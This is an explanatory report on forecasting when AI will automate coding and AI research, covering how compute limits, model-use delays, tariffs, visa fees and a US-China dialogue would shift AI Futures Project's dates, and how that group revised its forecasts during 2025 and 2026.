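These figures ignore automation, although AI would be doing much of the research by the time the rule began. If AI did all the research labour, a fivefold cut would delay progress by about 18 months, the time compute takes to grow fivefold at 3x a year. This is close to the figures without automation because AI workers also run on chips. Neither estimate applies in a software-only singularity.

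A rule that starts at the Automated Coder milestone delays later progress but not automated coding itself. If the same fivefold cut began now and lasted, automated coding would take 52 months instead of 36. AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should apply from roughly that milestone, but its members disagree about whether to impose them sooner. They agree on an immediate trial, preferably a requirement to spend 5% to 20% of compute on published safety research. For a company that uses 80% of its compute for R&D, this requirement would delay automated coding by about three weeks to three months if all the required compute came from other research. There would be no delay if the company served fewer customers instead.

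The delay also depends on whether the rule stays in force. If the government lifted it after its full effect had built up, the company could immediately return all its chips to training. The delay would then shrink from 16 months to about five, because only the lost algorithmic progress would remain. Similarly, if all research stopped for a year while chips kept arriving, later milestones would slip by only about five months. A forecaster who expects a rule to last two years should therefore not apply its full delay to milestones in the 2030s.

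### When each rule gains its time

In AI Futures Project's modelling, limiting AI research to a fixed share of compute adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The older-model rule allows faster progress at that stage but slows it more once AI is highly capable.

The compute rule lengthens each step by a similar factor, so it adds the most time to the steps that were already slow. In an example from AI Futures Project, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automated coding to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work. Because progress accelerates, the first half of that advance might take 14 months and the second half four. A rule that halved the pace would then add 14 months to the first half and four to the second.

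The older-model rule instead imposes a fixed wait of nine months. How much this hinders researchers depends on how much models improve in that time. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, and researchers lose little. In the last four months of the example, researchers would have to do the hardest work with a nine-month-old model from the slow first half.

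Anthropic has adopted a much weaker rule of this kind. Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build its successors, although he recommends 60 to 90 days. The next table shows how much of AI's contribution to research each wait removes, depending on how fast that contribution is growing. The calculation assumes continuous improvement, though new models arrive in steps.

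| Wait before a model can help with research | Contribution doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's recommendation) | 11–16% | 29–40% | 74–87% |
| Nine months (AI Futures Project) | 41% | 79% | Over 99% |

Anthropic's rule therefore has almost no effect on forecasts unless progress becomes much faster than it is now. Waiting rules are also easier to accept for people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, because they would expect such rules to cause little delay.

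AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development late, when it thinks the danger is greatest and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. But if companies slow down early, while their models are still weak, rivals have less to steal and the companies can use the time to improve their security. Waiting is also risky, since a government could change its mind or recognise the milestone for slowing down only after companies had passed it.

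### Would China catch up?

One objection to an American slowdown is that Chinese developers would keep going. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether. An American halt would slow China as well, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

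If Chinese developers took a year to close a gap of four to eight months, they would be advancing at between a third and two-thirds of the present American pace. AI 2027 assumed one-half for its Chinese developer in the summer of 2027, which is consistent with that range, but both estimates come from the same group. Nobody has observed Chinese developers working without new American models to learn from. During a pause, they could also keep copying existing American models, which would stay on sale, so they might close much of the gap quickly and slow down only as they caught up.

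The proposed minimums would probably use up America's whole lead over China. After a fivefold cut in R&D compute, the base case implies that American companies would need about a year to train a model better than the ones they already had. AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up at about the same time. The team accepts that a purely domestic slowdown can gain "at most a year or so", but says America could speed up again if China were about to pull ahead. Officials would then have to judge Chinese progress accurately some months in advance, because a large training run takes time even when the chips are ready.

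AI Futures Project argues that America could end up with a larger lead over China if its companies slowed down and improved their security first. The leading American companies probably cannot stop a determined state from stealing their model weights, so China might obtain the models produced by racing ahead almost immediately. However, IFP's programme for reaching SL5 would take two to three years, which is longer than a domestic slowdown could last before America lost its lead.

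Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the American and Chinese governments will agree on much. He argues that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also notes that President Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead. Companies face similar pressures, and UNN attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and Amodei's recommendation to investors' demands and competition from other laboratories.

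China's response is the main uncertainty about how long an American slowdown could last. If China also limited its developers, the slowdown could continue for years. Otherwise, a forecaster should expect the United States to relax its limits within about a year.

### AI 2040: a ten-year delay

In *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published shortly before these proposals, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree to limit AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict that it will happen.

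The ten years depend on each government being able to verify the other's actions. An American regulator can send auditors into American companies and protect whistleblowers, but each government would need stronger evidence about a rival state, which might tamper with equipment or hide chips. In the scenario, technicians modify data centres so that the centres can run models but not train them, and developers make all AI research public. Both governments would also need to keep the number of chips outside the agreement small.

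A long agreement creates a risk if chip production continues. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x a year. At that rate, developers would have more than 11 times as much compute after three years. If the agreement then collapsed, they could switch that compute to research, and progress might be much faster than before. To deal with this risk, AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is similar to nuclear deterrence but threatens computing power instead of cities.

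AI would still transform the economy under the plan. According to a footnote that a reader quoted, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s in the scenario's economic model, even with the limits in place.

One long comment on the plan questioned its politics. The scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they cannot separate from relations with China. The commenter thought most politicians treated the two as unrelated, and that candidates competing to sound tough on AI might promise to take over the companies instead. The commenter also argued that a government would have no reason to make a deal with China unless it believed superintelligence was near and dangerous, and that a government that believed this would be very unlikely to leave the technology in private hands. The claim about private ownership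 is the weaker one, because a government can control a dangerous industry through inspections and licences without owning it. The claim about the deal is stronger, because a government will not accept strict limits to reduce a risk it considers imaginary.

The agreement that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in September 2026 is far less ambitious. According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Neither statement commits either country to limit training.

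Even the incident channel needs further work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. McGuire thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that present relations allow. Such a dialogue could build some of the trust that Plan A requires, but it is not yet a reason to change a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

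## How one forecasting group revised its dates, 2025 to 2026

In the fourteen months after the visa fee, AI Futures Project revised its forecasts four times. It moved its dates later in December 2025 and earlier in April, August and November 2026. It gave reasons for each change, and none of the main ones was a government or company policy.

### The dates

A model's result and a forecaster's own median can move by different amounts. The model's result is the date its equations give for a particular set of inputs, while the forecaster's median also includes his adjustments for whatever he thinks the model leaves out.

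| Forecast | Milestone | Model result | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 (Lifland's version) | About 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 3–5 years later than the old model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Not stated separately | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | May 2028 (simple version, Kokotajlo's values) | November 2027 | January 2030 |
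| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's first entry is the least certain. It comes from a reply on the AI Futures Project blog in which an author, apparently Kokotajlo, described his own shift as "more like from 2027 to 2029".

The December 2025 revision came with the new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Lifland's own median moved by about two years, while the model's result under his settings moved by about five. His median moved less because he had never fully trusted the old model and had already set his date later than its result to allow for errors he could not identify.

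The authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, but press coverage treated the revision as a retreat from that date. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo said at the time that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

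In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, after METR updated its time-horizon tests and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his date about six months earlier.

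The August changes were smaller. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave 80% ranges of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time, with a median of January 2029. He thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

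In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) switched to a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. All the authors now thought it would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

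### Whether policy played a part

| Revision | New evidence about AI | Changes to the model or its settings | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Progress somewhat slower than the scenario | New model, with less help from AI before full automation | None named |
| April 2026 | Longer time horizons, rising revenue from coding tools | Faster doubling, shorter horizon required | None named |
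| August 2026 | Estimates of coding uplift, tests of research judgement | Two new ways to date an Automated Coder | Condition of no slowdown made explicit |
| November 2026 | METR's investigation of Anthropic | Model runs filtered to match METR's estimate | Same condition |

Policy could have affected the dates without being listed as a reason, by changing the projections of compute and labour used as inputs to the model. This is most likely to have happened in December 2025, because slower projected growth in those inputs accounted for about one of the five years under Lifland's settings. Nothing in the documents links that slower growth to tariffs, visas or any other policy.

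The evidence is firmer for August. According to AI Futures Project, Halstead noted that the team had not updated its input projections since December, so the January chip tariff and the Texas pause could not have changed the model's August results. The team could still have allowed for them by hand, but the adjustments it listed were for other things, such as shortages of training data and unknown errors. The one comment about inputs suggested they would be higher, not lower, because Halstead had come to expect more spending on AI.

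Since August the group has forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown can no longer change its dates. The November authors do discuss policy, but as a recommendation, calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

The visa fee, the tariffs, the Texas pause and the training pauses each justify moving the date by ten days or less. Shifts that small would have been hard to see in any case, because Lifland's 80% range in August covered 43 years.

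### Criticism of the original model

A pseudonymous writer, titotal, published a long technical critique of the April 2025 timelines model. Among other things, it criticized the version of the time-horizon method in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length.

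Today's measured horizon then has little effect on the forecast. The horizon takes roughly 16 doublings and 37 months to grow from 15 minutes to ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours. If models could manage only one-minute tasks today, the horizon would need four more doublings, which would add less than three months, compared with 18 months if the doubling time were constant.

Critics also objected to how much the forecast relied on AI speeding up research before it could fully automate coding. Lifland guessed in a forum discussion that without this speedup, his model's median would move from about 2029 to about 2031. The team had little data on the size of the speedup, and its December model assumed a smaller one.

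Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted that titotal had found some mistakes, said they would fix most of them and awarded a $500 bounty. But they did not accept that the mistakes undermined their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland argued in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that people have to make decisions that depend on such dates, whether or not anyone models the dates. For example, someone who goes to law school gives up a lot now for benefits spread over a career, and loses many of them if AI transforms the profession before they arrive.

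This is a good reason to estimate a date, but it does not show that a complicated model estimates it better than a rough guess. The group's later work supports each side on a different point. The December model implied that the old model's forecast had been several years too early, as critics suspected. The 2026 revisions then made 2027 realistic again, but on evidence that did not exist when the authors first defended that date.

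### Extrapolating coding uplift

Of the two methods the group added in August 2026, it prefers the one that extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the method tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift is 2x, that the excess over 1x doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20x. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

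The next table changes one of his values at a time.

| Value changed | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is only 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| An Automated Coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

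The 4x figure comes from a survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026. The 1.04x and 1.2x figures come from a METR study, but METR thought its results were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 32x figure comes from the full AI Futures Model.

The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. The later survey covered an unusually strong model, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly.

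However, the surveys are hard to compare because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always report twice the true excess, the measured doubling time is still right, but the present uplift is lower than reported and an Automated Coder arrives one doubling time later.

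The simple formula has no term for compute or hiring, so a forecaster has to model a policy shock by changing the doubling time. In the base case, slowing R&D compute growth from 3x to 2.5x a year cuts the pace of progress by about 15%. If uplift slows in proportion, the doubling time rises from 5 months to 5.9 and the wait from 21 months to 25.

The other new method extrapolates revenue. Annual revenue at the leading AI developer has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which is roughly a year of recent progress. The team guesses what revenue would accompany an Automated Coder, then uses this relationship to estimate the corresponding capability. A policy could distort this method's estimates, because a company that cancels a release loses revenue without its AI becoming less capable.

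The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident because he had chosen his values without calculating the results. Lifland, however, had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values. All three methods also use the same model with the same projections of compute and labour, so an error in those projections would shift all three dates in the same direction.

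### How fast reality is following AI 2027

The group also compares real events with the AI 2027 scenario. In August it judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in April.

The scenario's superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. It would take about 26 months at 90% of that pace and about 33 at 70%, which gives dates between May and the end of 2027. AI Futures Project calculated that an Automated Coder, the weaker milestone, would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The simple uplift method's date of May 2028 corresponds to about 61% of the scenario's pace to a superhuman coder, which is slower than the August grading.

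The overall figure of 65% combines parts that differ widely. The blog Second Thoughts objected that, by the group's own estimate, AI was giving only 17% of the uplift the scenario had predicted. The 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weaker measures of how useful AI is for real work. One of the forecasters replied that revenue at the leading companies, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

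This objection matters for automated coding because uplift is the closest of these measures to the milestone. The shortfall arose partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The rise from 65% to 70–90% may also be partly due to the group dropping several older predictions about benchmarks and compute in August.

The group's least accurate prediction was about public concern over AI, which barely rose in the survey the group had chosen. That error is weak evidence about how fast AI improves. For predicting automated coding, the grading would be more useful if it left out public concern and gave uplift more weight.

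### The November revision and its critics

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the largest single influence on the November forecast. METR had estimated Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times its old rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI, so AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate.

The AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's August settings, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027, even though their August grading had found overall progress behind schedule.

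They then kept only the model runs in which AI had raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal by November 2026. The median run reached a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. The dates were later when the runs also had to match an estimate of 1.2 times normal in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations, which mostly left out further speed-ups from automation, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

This filtering discards most of the slower runs, so the forecast is sensitive to errors in METR's estimate. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the normal pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to between 1.2 and 2.6 times normal. The low end would have been much less surprising under the August model.

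Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to narrow that range. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings but thought people were drawing too much from them. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not show that an automated researcher would quickly outperform experts in every other field. The automated researcher might lack data from those fields, for example. This objection weakens the forecast of an automated researcher less than the forecast of AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything.

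Tadepalli also argued that more compute for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration, since METR had ruled out faster growth only in training compute. If so, AI labour explains less of the new pace than the group assumed, and export rules, tariffs and grid pauses matter more to the forecast because they affect the supply of chips for experiments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam raises another objection by comparing the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

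METR and Naam could both be right. An AI assistant can double the pace of research while people choose its tasks and correct its mistakes, and still fail at long projects on its own. An AI that replaces researchers has to handle those projects, so Naam's data are a reason to doubt that AI will move from assisting researchers to replacing them as quickly as the recent acceleration suggests. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, because Anthropic has not released comparable figures.

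Mowshowitz took a middle position. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody acted to slow development. His estimate seems to fit the evidence better than the group's forecast, because the case for 2027 relies heavily on one company's results over about a year.

### Expert panels and Metaculus

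Wider groups of forecasters were more cautious about acceleration in 2025. METR (2025) published forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Even if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert gave only a 20.5% chance that progress would become three times as fast, and the median superforecaster gave 18%.

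Both groups thought it unlikely that compute would be built much faster. They thought the most likely source of faster progress was improvements made after a model's main training. AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would not have changed their views much, because many already expected that by 2027. The survey recorded their views only once, so it cannot show whether they later moved towards AI Futures Project's dates. METR's finding at Anthropic does not prove them wrong, because a threefold acceleration is at the top of METR's plausible range.

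The website Metaculus combines public forecasts of when a developer will first announce a general AI system. Its question does not exclude a government ban or a voluntary pause, so a forecaster who expects one should give a later date. News of a treaty could therefore move the Metaculus date later while AI Futures Project's date stayed the same, even if both sets of forecasters agreed about the technology.

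## How to revise a forecast after a policy change

A forecaster who hears of a new policy should first check whether the forecast covers it. The dates that AI Futures Project has published since August 2026 assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so even a strict law to slow AI would not change them. The group thinks this kind of forecast is more informative than one that includes guesses about how likely each possible slowdown is. It also wanted to clear up confusion about its earlier dates. Its documents had implied that those dates allowed for slowdowns, but the authors had hardly thought about the question, and some had assumed that the dates did not.

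### Should a forecast include regulation?

Critics of forecasts that assume no slowdown argue that regulation may matter more than anything else. If it delayed AI by 20 years, all those forecasts would get the date badly wrong, even if the forecasters had stated the assumption openly. Governments already regulate nuclear power and human cloning tightly, and they could also control chip factories, which are expensive and hard to hide. In 2020, they restricted social and business life within weeks when they thought the threat from COVID-19 was big enough.

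Others doubt that governments will act in time. They expect the public to get used to each advance and politicians to turn AI into a partisan issue. A government that understood what advanced AI could do might also want it for itself.

New policies could delay an Automated Coder by anywhere from months to years. In the base case, a worldwide tax that doubled the price of compute would delay it by six to seven months. One participant in an earlier online debate thought there was a more than 10% chance of controls that would leave the largest developers with 99% less effective compute than they would otherwise have. At base-case rates, they would need about two and a half years to make up that loss. A 10% chance of such a loss adds three months to the expected date, more than all the policy changes of 2025 and 2026 together justify. So the critics are right that a forecast of what will actually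 happen has to account for regulation, including rules nobody has proposed yet.

A forecast without regulation is still useful to policymakers. A government deciding whether to limit training needs to know what would happen if it did nothing, and it cannot learn that from a forecast that already includes its likely decision. For this reason, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for British officials, leaves out any action by the British government. But a student choosing a career needs a forecast date that takes regulation into account.

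### Combining forecasts under different policies

A forecaster can produce both kinds of forecast by making a separate one for each possible policy and then combining them:

P(milestone by a date) = Σ P(policy) × P(milestone by that date, given the policy)

The sum runs over all the policies the forecaster considers possible, including "no slowdown". These policies have to cover every case without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 100%.

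The next table uses invented numbers. The forecaster gives a 70% chance to no slowdown and 30% to a long halt in training.

| Automated Coder by the end of | No slowdown | Long halt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 0% | 21% |
| 2028 | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| 2030 | 70% | 3% | 50% |
| 2035 | 85% | 25% | 67% |
| 2040 | 92% | 50% | 79% |

The median is the end of 2028 without a slowdown and the end of 2040 with a halt. Averaging the two with weights of 70% and 30% gives August 2032, but the overall median is the end of 2030. The average is wrong because the overall median depends on how much probability each distribution has before a given date, which the two medians alone don't determine. If the median with a halt were 2060 instead of 2040, the average would move six years later, but the overall median would move by about six months at most, since almost none of the probability before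 2031 comes from the halt.

Averaging dates works better when delays are small. If a policy moves the whole distribution by a few weeks, the mean and the median both move by about that much. Averaging fails if a policy might permanently prevent the milestone, because there is then no average date.

The same formula helps with published forecasts that depend on a condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance of it arriving by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from different questions,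 but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel's forecast seem about seven years earlier than it was.

Governments and companies are more likely to restrict AI after it has done something alarming, so a new restriction can be evidence that AI is further ahead than people thought. Suppose a pause delays automated coding by six months, but the incident that caused it shows that models are four months ahead of the forecast. The forecast date for automated coding should then move only two months later. A forecaster should record the two changes separately, because the pause may end while the evidence about the models still applies.

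### The steps

The procedure below converts a policy announcement into a new date.

1. Name the input that the policy changes, such as training compute, the number of researchers or the chance of a theft. If it changes none of them, leave the date alone.
2. Estimate how much the input has actually changed. Count chips delivered instead of licences granted, and researchers who did not arrive instead of visa applications that employers did not file.
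3. Decide whether the change is a one-off loss or slower growth. In the base case, losing a fifth of R&D compute once costs about two months, while a lasting fall in its growth from 3x to 2.5x a year costs six.
4. Allow for delay, evasion and reversal. The effect may take a year or more to reach new models, companies may find a way round the rule, and a court or a new government may end it.
5. Run the model with the old input and the new one, and take the difference between the two dates.
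6. Subtract whatever the forecast already included.
7. Revise any other forecasts that use the same input, without counting the effect twice.

The third step is often the hardest, because a one-time loss and slower growth look the same in the first months of data. A company that receives fewer chips this quarter may have lost one shipment, or it may keep receiving fewer every quarter. Until more data arrive, the forecaster can give each possibility a probability. If slower growth has a 25% chance, the expected delay in the example above is three months (25% of six months plus 75% of two).

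For the fifth step, Whitfill and colleagues provide an online tool that converts any path of compute, in dollars or operations, into a path of time horizons. Their equations assume that new chips improve models immediately, but they acknowledge a delay between obtaining compute and releasing a model trained on it, which the forecaster has to add separately.

In a model with a fixed growth rate, a policy change moves every possible date by a similar factor, but in a fuller model it can move the late dates much more than the early ones. AI Futures Project has told a reader that bad news about the pace of AI could make its forecast less certain, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. A forecaster should therefore publish the new range as well as the new median.

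### What the forecast already included

Suppose a policy would delay automated coding by six months, and a forecaster has given it a 60% chance of being adopted. The expected date then includes 60% of six months, or 3.6 months of delay. If the government adopts the policy, the expected date moves only 2.4 months later. If the government rejects it, the date moves 3.6 months earlier.

| Chance given beforehand | Move if adopted | Move if rejected |
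|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 months later | 0.6 months earlier |
| 60% | 2.4 months later | 3.6 months earlier |
| 90% | 0.6 months later | 5.4 months earlier |

In each row, the two moves cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, because a forecaster who expected the date to move later on average should already have moved it.

A long run of small revisions in one direction can be rational if there is some chance of a large one in the other. Suppose the 60% chance of adoption covers the next 12 months, and the chance of adoption each month, if it hasn't happened yet, is constant. If six months pass without adoption, the chance of it in the remaining six is about 37%. The expected delay has then fallen from 3.6 months to 2.2, and the forecaster has moved the date earlier by about a week every month. Adoption at that point would move the date 3.8 months later.

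The forecast may also include a slowdown unrelated to policy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and using the result. On that estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, whereas its current growth of 2.2x a year would give it one around 2030. If compute growth falls in 2028, a forecaster who attributes the whole drop to a tariff or a grid rule will overestimate the policy's effect. That effect is the difference between the company's actual growth and the growth it would have had without the policy, which may already have been slowing.

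A chip tariff shows how the steps reduce the size of a revision. Suppose a government announces a 25% duty on AI chips and servers, which would raise the cost of a data centre by 15%. Officials then exempt a third of purchases, so the cost rises by only 10%. In the base case, this one-off loss causes a delay of about four weeks. If the forecaster sees a 25% chance that the courts strike the duty down before it has much effect, the expected delay is three weeks. If the forecaster had already included a 40% chance of such a duty, the forecast date should move later by 60% of three weeks, or about 13 days.

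The forecaster has to treat the risk of reversal consistently. If the 40% was the chance that a government would announce a duty, the estimated delay should be reduced to account for the risk of a court ruling, as in this example. If the 40% was the chance of a duty that survives the courts, the calculation should use the full four weeks and the new chance of survival, 75%. The rise from 40% to 75% would then move the date by 35% of four weeks, or about ten days.

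### The cases compared

The table applies the same steps to the policy changes of 2025 and 2026. The calculated effects include any part that forecasters had already expected.

| Policy | Input | Announced change | Observed change | Time before it affects AI models | Calculated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B visa fee | Researchers | $100,000 for each new worker from abroad | About 700 payments in the first year, then blocked | Months for hires, years for students | At most ten days later |
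| Tariffs of 2025 and 2026 | Price of compute | Duties on most imports, then 25% on some chips | AI hardware for American use largely exempt | A year or more | At most nine days later |
| Texas grid pause | Grid connections | No new approvals until an audit | Apparently still in force in early December 2026, with building under way | Immediate for finished sites | About a week later at most |
| H200 sales to China | China's compute | Nearly 900,000 chips approved | About 10,000 at each of several large companies | 13 to 21 months | About five days' gain for Chinese developers from 50,000 chips |
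| Limits on renting chips to China | China's compute | Licences for large users | Too early to tell | Immediate once access ends | Up to 2.7 months' loss for Chinese developers |
| Cuts to federal cyber agencies | Chance of theft | Smaller agencies | CISA lost about a third of its staff | One to three years | Rival 16 days to seven weeks earlier on average, if the cuts prevent SL4 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pauses | Research time | Partial halts of days to weeks | Other research continued | Immediate | About a week later |
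| Proposed compute minimums | R&D compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Not adopted | From the Automated Coder onwards | Later milestones about 16 months later |

The announced and observed changes differ most for the H200. Using the approved number in a compute forecast caused a larger error than a poor choice of growth model would. For the visa fee and the tariffs, the exemptions were already in the official documents or followed within days, so a careful reader could have avoided most of the error.

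Observed changes can also understate a policy's eventual effect. The Texas pause has done little so far because many builders had permits or their own power, but a longer pause could affect sites that don't yet need either. The limits on rented chips may seem harmless for 90 days because operators have that long to apply for a licence. In such cases, a forecaster who waits for data will revise too late. Until the data arrive, the forecaster should use the announced change and attach a probability to it.

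The first three rows and the company pauses affect the leading American developers, and their upper limits add up to about a month. The likely total is smaller, because they are unlikely to all hold back the same company at the same time. For example, a company that already lacks power for its chips isn't held back further when a tariff leaves it with fewer chips.

### Changes in who leads

Three of the policies in the table have little effect on when someone first automates coding, but they change how far the rival lags behind the leader. A forecaster who records only the first date would miss that change, so it is better to record a date for each country's leading developer and work out the first date from those.

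Suppose again that the leading American company needs 36 months to build an Automated Coder and a Chinese rival needs 42. If the United States alone imposes a lasting fivefold cut in R&D compute, the American company needs 52 months, 16 more than before. The Chinese rival then builds the world's first Automated Coder in month 42, ten months ahead of the American company but only six months later than the first would have arrived without the cut.

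This calculation assumes that the rival keeps up its old pace, which is doubtful because Chinese developers rely partly on American models and methods. If the rival's date moves later too, the worldwide delay is between 6 and 16 months. If the United States relaxed its rule when China was about to overtake it, the delay would be shorter.

Such links between developers make it easy to count an effect twice. A forecaster who believes that Chinese companies stay close to American ones by copying their models has already included the copying in the Chinese companies' expected pace. Moving their dates earlier for copying, and again for a stolen model that would close the same gap, would exaggerate their progress. A theft should move the dates only to the extent that it gives the companies something they could not have copied.

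Double counting is also common within one country. Suppose a forecaster lowers projected compute growth after an export rule or a tariff. A year later, new AI models have shorter time horizons than the old trend predicted, so the forecaster also lengthens the doubling time. If the missing compute caused the shorter horizons, the second change counts the policy's effect again. The forecaster should compare the new models with the forecast made after the policy, and revise again only if they fall short of it.

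Later milestones need a similar check. If a takeoff forecast starts from the date of automated coding, delaying that date also delays takeoff, so adding the delay again would count it twice. The time between milestones may still change. AI Futures Project notes that limits imposed early lengthen both the wait for an Automated Coder and the takeoff after it, but lengthen the takeoff by less.

### How well forecasters respond to news

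The best evidence on updating forecasts comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions in *Small steps to accuracy*. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and measured separately how often people changed their forecasts and by how much.

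The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled ones tended to re-enter the same number or make rare, large revisions. Frequent updaters looked up more information and improved over time. Those who updated in small steps seem to have had an advantage mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. Making smaller changes to a poor first forecast will not make it accurate.

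Training can help. The researchers gave about half the participants, chosen at random, an hour of instruction. According to an article in Scientific American, those people then updated their forecasts more often and in smaller steps, and were more accurate than the others.

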